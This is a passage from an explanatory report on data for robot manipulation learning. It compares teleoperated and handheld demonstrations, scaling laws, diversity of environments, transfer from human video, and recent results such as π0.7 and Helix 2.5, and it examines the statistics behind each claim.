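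Each robot produces little data. AgiBot World, a large teleoperated dataset from 2025, contains 2,976 hours of data from 100 two-armed robots in a purpose-built hall of 4,000 square metres, or about 30 hours per robot. The figures given earlier for RT-2 work out to roughly 28 demonstrations per robot per working day. If a demonstration lasted 30 seconds, that is about 14 minutes of data a day, though each robot may have stood idle on many of those days.

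Suppose, using invented prices, that the operator and the assistant cost $25 an hour each, the robot and its upkeep cost $10 an hour, and half of each hour yields usable recordings. A usable hour then costs $120. A dataset of 10,000 usable hours would cost $1.2 million and require ten robots working single shifts for a year. At the same rates, 500,000 usable hours would cost $60 million and require 500 robots for a year.

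### Recording without a robot

A cheaper method collects data without a robot. A person does the chore with a handheld gripper that has a camera on it, and software works out the gripper's movements from the video and a motion sensor. The best-known design is the Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI), from 2024. The policy learns to predict the gripper's movements, and a robot with a similar gripper calculates the joint angles that produce them.

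Teleoperation is slow, and the operator usually can't feel what the gripper is touching, often sees the scene poorly and has to wait for the robot to respond. In Wei and colleagues' data, 300 teleoperated demonstrations of a task lasted 3 to 7 hours (36 to 84 seconds each), while 3,200 handheld ones lasted 10 to 20 hours (11 to 23 seconds each). An hour of handheld data therefore contains three to four times as many attempts as an hour of teleoperated data, which makes dataset sizes in hours hard to compare.

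Handheld recording loses accuracy because the software has to infer the gripper's position, which is harder in dark rooms or near blank walls. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, could use about 90% of their handheld demonstrations. They avoided drawers and doors because, when a large object fills the view, the software can treat a moving camera as still. A person may also move in ways that the robot's arm cannot follow.

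Wei and colleagues designed their device to fix these problems. Cameras on the operator's head track markers on both hands, with an average error of about 3 mm. Software then replays every recording on a simulated robot to check that the arm could perform the motion. About 96% of recordings pass both stages.

They then compared the two kinds of data on a real two-armed robot. They fine-tuned three models twice each, once on handheld and once on teleoperated demonstrations, and tested every version 40 times on each of four tasks: wiping a stain, folding a shirt, putting a remote control in a box and sorting vegetables from fruit.

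| Model | Handheld data | Teleoperated data |
|---|---|---|
| StarVLA-QwenPI | 51.3% | 53.8% |
| π0.5 | 77.5% | 74.4% |
| LingBot-VA | 56.9% | 57.5% |

In total, the teleoperated and handheld demonstrations each led to 297 successes in 480 attempts. With that many attempts, a true difference of up to about six percentage points could have gone unnoticed. The result is more impressive because only the teleoperated demonstrations came from the test room. However, the robot had the same grippers and wrist cameras as the handheld device, so the policy didn't have to cope with a different gripper or camera view. A company whose robots have other grippers can't count on the same result.

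The handheld versions also had roughly ten times as many demonstrations. On the remote-control task, π0.5 succeeded in 37.5% of attempts after training on 400 handheld demonstrations, 65% after 800, 70% after 1,600, 85% after 3,200 and 82.5% after 6,400. After training on about 300 teleoperated demonstrations from the test room, it succeeded in 77.5%. It therefore took several handheld demonstrations from elsewhere to match one teleoperated demonstration from the test room.

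At the invented prices above, the two datasets cost about the same. If a person with a handheld device costs $26 an hour and spends half of it recording, a usable hour costs about $54. Fifteen usable hours cost about $810, compared with $600 for five hours of teleoperation. The advantage of the handheld method is that many people can record in many places at once, before the company has built any robots.

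Wei and colleagues also noticed that LingBot-VA moved more fluently after training on handheld data and paused more for small corrections after training on teleoperated data. On the remote-control task, the model trained on handheld data often grasped decisively but then needed several tries when the contact was imperfect. They suggest recording more corrections and second grasps, which fits the earlier finding that a policy recovers badly from mistakes its demonstrators never had to correct.

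### Goldberg's 100,000-year gap

Goldberg's estimate, published in an August 2025 editorial in *Science Robotics*, compares robot data with the text and images used to train large vision-language models. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view that material, a figure Goldberg takes from a social media post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence. The largest teleoperated dataset reported at the time held about one year of recordings, which many robots and operators had made in under a year. At one year of data per year, collecting as much robot data as the models' training data would take 100,000 years.

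Goldberg doubts that simulation or internet video can fill the gap soon, for reasons covered in later sections, and proposes putting robots to work first. Engineers would combine learned models with what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering", such as explicit motion planning, to make a robot reliable enough for one narrow job. The robot would then collect data as it worked, which could be used to improve it and prepare it for related jobs. His examples are Waymo's taxis and the parcel-sorting machines of Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded. Ambi's machines collected 22 years of data in four years. Parcels vary a lot, but the task and the surroundings hardly do, so it is unclear how much this approach would help robots work in kitchens.

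The editorial appeared alongside *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025), a written version of a debate that Goldberg organised at a large robotics conference that May. Goldberg accepts that general models trained on large amounts of data will eventually win, so he disagrees with the optimists mainly about how soon that will happen.

The calculation quickly became outdated because it assumes a constant rate of collection. It also leaves out handheld and wearable devices, which have supplied most of the growth since. By November 2025, the robotics company Generalist was adding more than 10,000 hours a week, or about 59 years of recordings per year. The gap would close in about 1,700 years at that rate, or in about 11 years if the rate doubled every year.

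The target of 100,000 years is doubtful too. It treats an hour of reading as equal to an hour of handling objects, and nobody knows whether a robot needs as many hours of handling as a language model needs of reading. Vision-language-action models also start with much of that web knowledge in their weights. In Goldberg's favour, most of the new recordings come from people's hands rather than from robots, so they would not count as robot data in his sense.

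### Power laws and the price of halving an error

Whether a company needs 100,000 years of data or a hundred depends on how fast performance improves. In many areas of machine learning, error falls roughly as a power law,

$$E(n) = c\,n^{-\alpha},$$

where $n$ is the amount of data and $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to experiments. On a graph with logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope $-\alpha$. Multiplying the data by $k$ multiplies the error by $k^{-\alpha}$. Setting $k^{-\alpha} = 1/2$ gives

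$$k = 2^{1/\alpha},$$

so each halving of the error takes the same multiple of the data, however much the company already has.

| α | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.3 | 10 times | 2,200 times |
| 0.1 | 1,000 times | 10 billion times |

Prediction error cannot fall to zero if people do the same thing differently on different days, so some fits include a floor. Wei and colleagues pretrained a model on 4,000 hours of handheld data and fitted

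$$E(S) = E_\infty + A\,S^{-\alpha},$$

where $S$ is the number of action chunks the model had processed and $E_\infty$ is the floor. On held-out recordings of familiar tasks they found $\alpha = 0.268$, which means 13 times as much training to halve the part of the error above the floor. On ten tasks that were absent from pretraining, $\alpha$ was 0.095. At that rate, halving the error takes about 1,500 times as much.

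These exponents come from a single pass through one fixed dataset, so they measure how a model improves as it works through that dataset, not how much a company would gain by collecting a larger one. Measuring that gain requires training separate models on datasets of different sizes.

### The datasets of 2025 and 2026

Generalist's November 2025 blog post, *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, describes a model trained on 270,000 hours of people handling objects in thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. By April 2026 the dataset had passed 500,000 hours. If each person records 20 usable hours a week, the stated pace of 10,000 hours a week requires 500 people.

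To measure how much more pretraining data helps, Generalist pretrained models on subsets of different sizes and then fine-tuned each on 16 sets of tasks. Prediction error on those tasks fell as a power law in the number of pretraining recordings. A model with 1 billion weights soon stopped improving with more data, while models with 6 and 7 billion kept improving.

Generalist also ran blind comparisons on real robots, and success rates rose with more pretraining. The best results, up to 99% in some cases, came from combining the whole pretraining set with more than 550 hours of recordings of the tasks themselves, so task-specific data was still needed even with pretraining on this scale.

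Its successor, GEN-1, got by with far less of it. Generalist reports average success of 99% after about one hour of robot data per task, compared with 64% for GEN-0 and 19% for a model without pretraining:

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The base model was trained without robot data, so it had to learn both the robot and the task from that one hour. This is strong evidence that recordings of people can prepare a model for robot work. It doesn't isolate the effect of adding more recordings, because GEN-1 also had more computing power, new training methods and reinforcement learning (learning from the results of its own attempts). Generalist acknowledges that some of the tasks it tried did not reach 99%. The three in the table are also repetitive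 jobs for which the robot had specific training, which is much easier than working in an unfamiliar kitchen.

The electronics company Xiaomi tested its model in unfamiliar rooms. Xiaomi Robotics' *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), the web page that introduced the model, reports pretraining on 100,000 hours of handheld recordings from more than 1,700 settings. A second stage of training used about 10,000 hours of data, including about 7,200 from Xiaomi's own robots in real homes.

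The technical report *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes an experiment that varied only the pretraining data. The experiment used at most 20,000 of the 100,000 hours because computing power was limited. Every version of the model then went through the same second stage of training, and the team tested each one on storing shoes, packing a bag, organising a table and tidying a sofa. These tasks had appeared in training, but the rooms and the individual objects were new.

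| Handheld data in pretraining | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 74% |
| About 2,500 hours | 53% | 47% |
| About 10,000 hours | 69% | 31% |
| About 20,000 hours | 75% | 25% |

The first 2,500 hours of data doubled the success rate, and the last 10,000 added six percentage points. The three failure rates with pretraining happen to fit a power law with α of about 0.3, so halving the failures would take about ten times as much data. Cutting the failure rate from 25% to 1% would take about 40,000 times as much, or 800 million hours (about 90,000 years).

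This calculation is not a reliable forecast, because it extends a line through three uncertain points by a factor of 40,000. On the shoe task, models of three sizes succeeded in 58%, 75% and 92% of attempts, which is what 7, 9 and 11 successes out of 12 would give. If the team made so few attempts per task, the last six-point gain could be chance. The calculation does show how expensive the last few percentage points become when the only change is more data of the same kind. GEN-1 reached 99% with training on each particular task instead.

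Pretraining also reduces the amount of robot data needed for that extra training. With under 10 hours of robot data per task on average, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeded in 75% of attempts at four new tasks, against 40% for π0.5. With up to four times as much data, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 rose to 85% and π0.5 to 53%.

### More places or more recordings

A company with money for 1,000 demonstrations could record them all in one kitchen or spread them over fifty. Lin and colleagues tested this choice in 2024. They taught a robot arm to pour from a bottle into a mug and to place a computer mouse on its pad. The demonstrations were recorded with a handheld device in up to 32 environments, each with its own set of objects. They tested the trained policies in eight new environments with new objects and scored each step, with a maximum of 1.

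Their published scores include four datasets for each task with nearly the same total, about 450 demonstrations, spread over different numbers of environments:

| Environments | Demonstrations in each | Pouring | Placing the mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 110 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| 8 | about 56 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 16 | about 28 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 32 | about 14 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

Extra demonstrations in the same environments soon stopped helping. With 16 environments and 64 sets of objects, going from 800 to 6,400 demonstrations changed the score from 0.78 to 0.73 for pouring and from 0.66 to 0.63 for the mouse. Lin and colleagues recommend using as many environments as possible, with one set of objects and about 50 demonstrations in each. Following this advice, four people recorded enough demonstrations in one afternoon to train policies for two more tasks. Success rates in new environments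 were between 85% and 92.5% on all four tasks.

Success varied widely around the averages. Pouring succeeded in all five attempts in some rooms but in only two of five in another. Each policy could do only one task.

Recording in many rooms also varies factors that nobody thought to list. Missing those factors was the weak point of collecting data one factor at a time.

Lin and colleagues fitted power laws to the shortfall from a perfect score. For the mouse task, the published scores give an exponent α of about 0.68, so halving the shortfall takes 2.8 times as many environments. They predicted that a score of 0.99 would need 1,191 environments but did not test this. The true number could be much lower because the fit is loose. Going from 16 to 32 environments cut the shortfall by 62%, while the fitted law predicts 38%.

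Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) at Physical Intelligence also tested, in *π0.5*, how performance changes with the number of homes in the training data. They trained versions of the model on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, and set the length of training so that every version saw the same number of different samples. In mock homes that were absent from training, they tested each version on putting dishes in a sink, packing a drawer, putting away laundry and making a bed. Performance generally improved with the number of locations.

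Another version, trained for comparison on data from the test homes themselves, did about as well as the version trained with data from 104 other locations. This suggests that unfamiliar homes were no longer the main cause of the remaining failures, although ten attempts per task are too few to reliably detect a modest gap.

The result depended on the rest of the training data, which included other robots, laboratory tasks and web images. Versions trained only on recordings from the 104 locations, or only on recordings from the test homes, did significantly worse. Black and colleagues also found that the model's ability to follow instructions improved more slowly for new categories of object than for new examples of familiar ones. Some categories, such as gravy boats, may not appear even in a hundred homes.

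According to later work, variety in the movements matters as well as variety in the places. When Wei and colleagues tested their pretrained model on ten new tasks, its predictions improved fastest for handling utensils and slowest for folding cloth. Placing objects made up more than a third of the pretraining data, and folding made up less than 1%. They conclude that pretraining on the right kind of contact matters more than pretraining on the object itself. Recordings from another thousand kitchens would probably not teach a table-clearing robot to gather up a tablecloth if none of them showed someone doing it.

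Generalist likewise found that data quality and diversity matter more than volume. It compared models pretrained on eight datasets from different suppliers and collection methods. But the best and worst models differed by only about 5% in prediction error on dexterous tasks, and the comparison included no robot trials.

### From prediction error to reliable behaviour

Low prediction error is useful only if it helps the robot succeed, and the relationship between the two is not simple. Suppose an attempt takes 400 decisions and a single wrong one ruins it. With an error rate of 1% per decision, the robot succeeds in 2% of attempts. Halving the error rate raises that to only 13%, while cutting it to 0.1% raises it to 67%. If the robot can recover from mistakes, all three success rates are higher.

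Measured prediction errors are also averages over recorded moments, most of which are easy. Lin and colleagues compared prediction error with scores on the real robot and got mixed results. For the pouring task, the correlation between the two was −0.98 when they added environments and objects, but −0.73 when they added only objects. A training method that adjusted only a small set of extra weights gave a lower error than full training (0.0049 against 0.0060) but a worse score on the robot (0.72 against 0.90).

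A larger comparison, *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026), found an outright reversal. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations of a cheap robot arm dropping a ball into a basket, then compared the prediction error of 82 trained models on 25 held-out demonstrations with the results of 930 attempts on the real arm.

Within each kind of policy, models with lower error tended to succeed more often, but the number of training demonstrations predicted success just as well. Among models trained on the same demonstrations from different random starting weights, error did not predict success. Across kinds of policy, lower error was associated with worse performance. A diffusion policy had the lowest error and succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts.

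Part of the reversal comes from the scoring, because Cowling measured error over 24 future steps for the diffusion policy and 100 for another policy. Only SmolVLA and π0.5 can be compared fairly, since both were scored over 50 steps after training on 200 demonstrations. Their errors were almost the same (4.98 and 5.11), but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of attempts and π0.5 in 73%.

Nearly all of that difference came from attempts in which the arm never moved, which made up 47% of SmolVLA's attempts and 96% of the diffusion policy's. Many recordings began with a pause before the operator moved, so a policy could learn that an arm at rest stays at rest. When the arm stays still, the camera image remains almost unchanged, so the policy keeps the arm still. Testing on held-out demonstrations cannot reveal this problem, because the operator eventually moved in every one. Removing the pauses from the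 training data raised the diffusion policy's success from 2 of 40 attempts to 34 of 70, while its measured error got slightly worse.

Cowling studied one simple task with small datasets and ran the tests in dimmer light than the demonstrations, so the exact numbers may not carry over to a model trained on 100,000 hours. Prediction error was still informative about the attempts that got started, where SmolVLA's error had a correlation of −0.81 with success.

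Xiaomi, Generalist and Simple AI all found that pretraining on more data lowered prediction error and raised success on real robots. In Wei and colleagues' tests, pretraining on 4,000 hours cut the error on ten new tasks by 41% and raised success on the four robot tasks from 51% to 69%. These results support collecting more data, but they don't show that prediction error can replace robot trials. Both measures improve with more data even when error fails to identify the better of two models trained on the same recordings, as happened in Cowling's experiment.

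## Training on people, other robots and the web

Handheld grippers record a chore almost the way a robot would do it, but someone has to do the chore with the device just to record it. People already clear tables with their bare hands every day, other companies' robots handle dishes too, and the web has pictures of almost every kind of plate. These sources contain far more of the situations a household robot will meet than its maker could record. But none of them shows that robot acting, so a company that trains on them replaces one kind of distribution shift with another.

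In September 2026, a humanoid robot whose model had learned from recordings of people succeeded in 56% of its attempts at chores in 30 unfamiliar homes, compared with 8% for a version trained without those recordings. It is less clear whether such robots can handle new situations in general or do well mainly where their enormous datasets contain something similar.

### What borrowed data lacks

Suppose a person films themselves clearing a table with dark plates and low sun in the window. The video covers a starting state that the company's own data lacks, but much else in it differs from what the robot will encounter. The camera moves with the person's head and records hands instead of grippers, so the same state produces different observations. The video contains no motor commands. Five fingers can also slide under a plate and lift it in ways a two-fingered gripper can't copy.

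Recordings from another robot do include commands, but for different joints. Web images and captions contain no commands at all.

The extra coverage from people, other robots and the web helps only if the network relates that data to the robot's own. If the network represents a plate in a person's hand and a plate in a gripper as unrelated inputs, a thousand hours of human video won't improve what the robot can do.

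### Turning hand movements into robot actions

Early methods avoided the need for the missing commands by using human video only to train the part of the network that processes images, which helps a robot recognise objects but doesn't teach it to move. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, by Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, reviews later substitutes for the commands. For example, some networks predict the paths of points on an object, while others compress the change between two video frames into a short code and treat the code as the action. Some researchers also edit the images, by masking parts of them or using a generative model to turn human hands into robot hands, according to Physical Intelligence's summary of the same study, *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025).

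Another approach is to give the robot a human shape. Figure's *Project Go-Big* argues for humanoid robots because their viewpoint and joints resemble a person's. Figure also used human movement to train balance and walking. The whole-body controller in *Introducing Helix 02* learned from more than 1,000 hours of human motion and from practice in simulation.

Kareer and colleagues, from Physical Intelligence and Georgia Tech, instead treated the person as one more robot. Their volunteers wore a phone on the head and a small camera on the palm side of each wrist. Software reconstructed how the head moved through the room and estimated the positions of 17 points on each hand. From the points on the palm, middle finger and ring finger, it calculated the hand's pose, meaning its position and tilt. If $T_t$ is the pose at time $t$, the action is the series of upcoming poses relative to the current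 one:

$$a_{t,i} = T_t^{-1}\,T_{t+i}, \qquad i = 1, \ldots, H.$$

An action might be "8 cm forward and 10 degrees to the left" from wherever a person's hand started. The pose of a robot's gripper can be described with the same kind of numbers, so one network can learn from both human and robot data with the same loss. The person's head movement represents the movement of the robot's wheeled base.

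The hand tracking is fairly rough, with an average error for a point on the hand of 25 mm and 49 mm on two public test datasets. When the evaluation first aligned the estimated hand with the true one, the errors fell to 6 mm and 9 mm, so the software gets the hand's shape about right but misplaces the whole hand by a few centimetres. Relative actions cancel out an offset that stays the same throughout a movement, but not one that drifts, and an error of a few centimetres can make a gripper miss a plate's rim. The head-mounted cameras that Simple AI used with its handheld device had an average error of about 3 mm.

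Kareer and colleagues left commands for opening and closing the gripper out of the human data because it is hard to tell from video how far a hand is open while it holds something. The robot has to learn when to close its gripper from robot recordings alone.

### Other robots and the web

Robot actions can be recorded as gripper poses, a format different robots can share, or as each robot's own joint angles. Ai and colleagues compared the two formats on two earlier Physical Intelligence models and found that gripper poses had no clear advantage in moving tasks from one robot to another, even though they don't depend on the lengths of the arm's segments. Their π0.7 model is trained on both formats, and a word in the prompt selects which one it produces. *RDT2* is also meant to control different robots without new training, but it relies on more than 10,000 hours of handheld recordings.

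Web data usually enters through co-training, in which each round of training mixes robot recordings with other tasks, such as answering questions about a photograph or marking an object's location. These tasks continue to train the abilities the model learned from the web, which fine-tuning on robot data alone may weaken. As a further safeguard, π0.7 prevents the action expert's errors from changing the vision-language model's weights. The vision-language model instead learns about movement by predicting actions as strings of symbols, much as it predicts words.

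A robot's training data can include far more from people, other robots and the web than from the robot itself. Only about 400 hours of the data that Black and colleagues used for π0.5 came from mobile robots in homes.

### When a few hours of human video help

Kareer and colleagues asked whether a robot could learn something that only the human recordings contained. They fine-tuned π0.5 on an even mix of human recordings and robot recordings of the most similar task. For each task, people recorded three to five hours, or roughly 200 to 600 demonstrations. They trained the comparison model on the same robot recordings but no human ones.

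| Test | What only people had shown | Robot data only | With human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a spice rack | This kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | This bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | These kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs | Sorting by colour | 57% | 78% |

The spice and dresser figures are success rates. The others are the percentage of objects that ended up in the right place, so a robot that put eggs into cartons at random still scored 57%.

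The team repeated the experiment with six starting models. The first had only the vision-language model's original training. Four more had also pretrained on 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the variety of scenes and tasks in the company's data for the target type of robot. The sixth added recordings from many other kinds of robot. Human data didn't help the first model or the one at 25%, and it may have hurt performance on the dresser task for models pretrained on up to 50% of the variety. It helped substantially from 75% upward, and most when pretraining included the other robots.

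The egg task separates the two effects. More varied pretraining soon stopped improving the model trained without human recordings, because no robot recording showed sorting. The score kept rising when human recordings were included, apparently because varied robot data had made the network better at learning from people.

Kareer and colleagues found support for this explanation by plotting the network's internal signals for human and robot recordings of the same tasks. Without robot pretraining, the human and robot signals formed separate clusters, and these overlapped more as pretraining became more varied. A robot needs this overlap to benefit from situations that only the human data covers, although the plots can't prove that the overlap caused the improvement.

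Kareer and colleagues describe a critical threshold of variety, but the evidence for a sharp threshold is weak. They ran 20 to 40 attempts per condition. With 30 attempts and success rates near 50%, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so a sudden jump and a steady climb would be hard to tell apart on any one task. The upward trend is more convincing because it appears on all four tasks.

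Human recordings mostly taught the robot what to do. On the spice rack, errors such as attempting the wrong step fell from 39% to 6%, while clumsy errors such as missed grasps fell only from 29% to 23%. On the dresser, the first kind of error fell from 62% to 23%, but clumsy errors rose from 12% to 26%, perhaps because the robot now got far enough into the task to make them. Eggs were an exception, because most of the improvement came from gentler placement.

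Kareer and colleagues found that an hour of human data helped nearly as much as an hour of data from the target robot on the egg and dresser tasks. On table clearing, however, human data alone led to a score of 25%, compared with 65% for data from the target robot. They also tried 400 demonstrations from a different robot arm on that task, which, like the human data, improved on the baseline but fell short of data from the target robot.

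The study suggests that the table-clearing company could prepare for a customer by having someone wear the cameras and clear the customer's table for three hours, with no robot in the house. But the spice and dresser tests took place in the same rooms where people had recorded, so they don't show how the robot would do in a home that nobody had filmed.

### Helix 2.5 in 30 homes

Figure tested that after pretraining on Index, a much larger collection of human recordings. Figure pays people to record their chores and jobs through a phone app. According to its *Introducing Index*, the app had more than 44,000 weekly users, who were uploading 30 minutes of video every second, or 4.9 years of video a day. If an hour of human video counted as an hour of robot data, closing Goldberg's gap of 100,000 years would take about 56 years at this rate.

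Software removes poor video recordings, and human analysts look for contributors who are trying to cheat. The software then compares each remaining clip with those already accepted and discards it if it is too similar. The remaining video contains 373 different tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 environments per 1,000 hours.

On 17 September 2026, Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, where robots were doing chores "without any new training" (Adcock, 2026). He linked to Figure's own account, *Helix 2.5: Zero-Shot 30-Home Generalization*. PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a summary of that account on a Korean developers' forum, explains that the homes and objects were new but the chores were not. Figure had fine-tuned a separate version of the model for each of three chores, using data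 from other places, and then used each version unchanged in all 30 homes.

Staff scattered toys over floors and furniture, dropped towels in crumpled heaps and pulled the bedding apart. The robot succeeded only if it finished the whole chore. Attempts had time limits, such as one minute per toy and three minutes per towel, and failed if a person had to step in for safety. *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, adds that the evaluation was blind.

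| Chore | Complete success | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting toys away | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Folding towels | All four folded and in the basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Making a bed | Pillows and duvet corners in place, duvet spread out | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

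Figure's text puts the overall rate without Index at 9%, but the counts in its chart give 8.3%.

All-or-nothing scoring exaggerates the difference in skill. If there are 14 toys and the robot has the same independent chance of collecting each, a 40% chance of collecting all of them implies a 94% chance per toy, and a 5% chance implies 81%. Index pretraining would then have cut the failure rate per toy threefold, from 19% to 6%, while raising the chance of collecting every toy eightfold. The 40% figure also understates the robot's usefulness to an owner who doesn't mind picking up the last toy.

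If all 420 attempts were independent, the margin of error on the 56% would be about five percentage points. Attempts in the same home share a floor plan, a bed and lighting, so the true margin for homes in general is wider. At the extreme, if every attempt in a home had the same result, the 30 homes would be the only independent samples, and the margin would be about 17 points. Even then, chance would not explain the gap between the two versions.

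Both versions had the same network design, task data and training settings, and differed only in pretraining. The version without Index started from random weights, so the result shows that pretraining on human recordings is far better than no pretraining. It doesn't show whether human recordings are better than web images or recordings from other robots, because Figure didn't compare them under the same conditions.

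*Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, by Tencent's technology news service 腾讯科技, reports a comparison between Figure's Helix 2.5 and its previous model, Helix 02, which started from a vision-language model. Helix 2.5 reached a similar success rate with half as much task data, even though Helix 02's data came from the place where Figure tested it. Figure also trained four models on increasing amounts of Index data, over an eightfold range, and found that each doubling lowered the error in predicting the robot's next actions by a predictable amount. Figure measured only prediction error in this experiment, and the earlier evidence shows that prediction error can be only loosely related to success.

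Part of the benefit may be that the robot learns to recover from mistakes. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a video in which the robot missed an object and tried again from another angle. Figure attributes this ability to Index pretraining. This is plausible because people at home often fumble and correct themselves, whereas careful demonstrators rarely do. According to the same report, the robot took more than five minutes to fold four towels.

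Varied robot data is one way to make human recordings useful, but it is not a requirement. Helix 2.5 had no robot pretraining and still gained a great deal from human data, which seems to contradict Kareer and colleagues. Generalist's GEN-1 had no robot data in its base model either. The likely explanation is the order and amount of data. Kareer and colleagues added a few hours of human video at the end, so the network had to have already learned how people and robots correspond. Figure began with a huge amount of human video and then used robot data to connect it to the robot's body. Figure's robot also looks more like a person than a pair of arms on a stand, so there is less difference between the two bodies to learn.

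### How π0.7 uses mixed-quality data

π0.7's training data also includes clumsy demonstrations and failed attempts, and the labels in its prompt are meant to stop it from copying their mistakes. Let $q$ be the quality of a recording. A policy trained on good and bad recordings without labels learns the mixture

$$\pi(a \mid o) = \sum_q p(q \mid o)\,\pi(a \mid o, q).$$

If 30% of the recordings at some point in a task are poor, the policy will make a poor movement there about 30% of the time. If the prompt includes the recording's quality $q$, the policy can learn a separate distribution $\pi(a \mid o, q)$ for each quality level, and the robot can then use the best one.

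In π0.7's training data, people scored each attempt's quality from 1 to 5 and marked the segments that contained a mistake. Software added the attempt's length, rounded to the nearest 500 time steps. During training, the prompt sometimes omits some or all of these labels, so the model also works without them. In use, the prompt specifies the best scores and a speed near the fast end of the recordings for that task. To strengthen the labels' effect, the model can compare its predictions with and without them at each refinement step and move the action further in the direction of the difference.

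Ai and colleagues tested the labels on laundry folding. They ranked the human demonstrations by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30%, the best 50%, the best 80% and all of them, each with and without labels. Without labels, adding lower-ranked demonstrations could make the robot perform worse. With labels, performance kept improving even as the average quality of the data fell. Labels therefore partly address the earlier finding that inconsistent demonstrations harm a policy, because they account for some of the inconsistency.

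The prompt can also contain subgoal images, which show what the robot's cameras should see a few seconds later. A picture of the gripper on the fridge handle shows where to hold it, which the instruction "open the fridge door" doesn't specify. A separate image generator with 14 billion weights makes new pictures at least every four seconds, starting from the current view. It learned from web data, human video and robot data, and its training data doesn't need motor commands because it predicts only images. π0.7 then has the easier task of finding the movement that leads from one picture to the next. Generated pictures differ from real ones, which is itself a distribution shift, so π0.7 trained on both.

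### π0.7 in new rooms and on a new robot

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from its training data. Each of the 14 scenarios was a sequence of three to six instructions, such as tidying items, using furniture or wiping up a spill. The robot followed a much larger share of the instructions with π0.7 than with π0.5 or its successor, π0.6. This measure is easier to score well on than Figure's, because a robot that follows 90% of single instructions would complete a sequence of six only 53% of the time if its errors were independent.

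The shirt-folding test changed the robot instead of the room. Most of the folding data came from small, light arms, but the test used two longer, heavier UR5e industrial arms. For comparison, ten of the company's most experienced operators teleoperated the same arms to fold shirts. They averaged 375 hours of practice on various robots but had never folded a shirt with this one. They succeeded in 80.6% of attempts, and π0.7, using subgoal images, succeeded in 80%.

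The ten operators made only three attempts each. With 30 attempts, an observed rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate from 63% to 90%, so the near-perfect match is partly luck. The operators would probably also have improved after folding a few more shirts. The way the robot folded is more informative than the match, because the model had adapted the movement to the new body instead of replaying the old one. On the small arms, operators often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table, but on the UR5e the model grasped from directly above, which suits the larger arms better.

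Robots still succeed less often at unfamiliar tasks. According to Ai and colleagues, success rates are often above 90% for tasks in the training data and 60% to 80% for new tasks or new pairings of task and robot.

### New situations or close matches

These results would mean less if the training data already contained nearly the same situations. With step-by-step instructions from a person, π0.7 could load a sweet potato into an air fryer, although the company had recorded no robot doing so. But similar appliances appeared in its videos of people and in datasets from elsewhere. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that with so much data, they often can't tell whether a task is new. They suspect that the model may mostly be "remixing" familiar skills, but argue that generalisation consists of such remixing and that, in practice, the user benefits either way.

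The same doubt applies to Helix 2.5. Figure used an AI model and then human reviewers to check that the test toys, towels and bedding were absent from the data for each chore, but this check did not cover Index. According to 腾讯科技, no test chore made up more than 1.9% of Index, but 1.9% of 100,000 hours of video is still 1,900 hours of one chore.

Either way, whether the user benefits depends on whether the robot can recombine skills or needs a close match in its training data. If it can recombine skills, a new mixture of familiar parts should cause little trouble. If it needs a close match, it will tend to fail whenever it meets something its data lacks, so its failure rate will be roughly the missing mass, which is the probability of meeting such a thing. In the earlier example with a million kinds of odd episode, that probability was still almost one in ten per attempt after 100,000 recordings.

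One experiment comes close to deciding between the two explanations. Ai and colleagues retrained π0.7 without the 20% of robot data that had the most varied tasks, and again without a random 20%. Removing the varied data hurt performance much more on short tasks that were new to the robot. So variety matters more than volume, but both explanations predict this, because the most varied recordings are also the most likely to contain a close match to the new task.

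The reversed tasks are better evidence that π0.7 can recombine what it has learned. In all the company's table-clearing data, rubbish goes in the bin and dishes go in a tub. When told to do the opposite, π0.7 did much better than the earlier models, even though copying the most similar recordings would have put each item in the wrong place. In a second test, the robot had to move food from the microwave to the fridge when its training data showed only the reverse, and it needed subgoal images to succeed. Both tests reuse familiar grasps, so they show that π0.7 can rearrange the steps of a task, but not that it can produce a new movement.

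A more decisive test would remove the close matches. For each supposedly new task, the company would use retrieval software to find the most similar recordings, delete them and retrain the robot. For comparison, it would also retrain after deleting the same number of recordings at random. Repeating this with broader definitions of "similar" would show how far the robot can go beyond its data. For the air fryer, the first round would delete every air fryer, the next every appliance with a pull-out basket, and the last every drawer. The robot had been relying on close matches if its success rate collapsed in the first round, but applying what it knew about drawers to an air fryer if the rate stayed high until the drawers were deleted.

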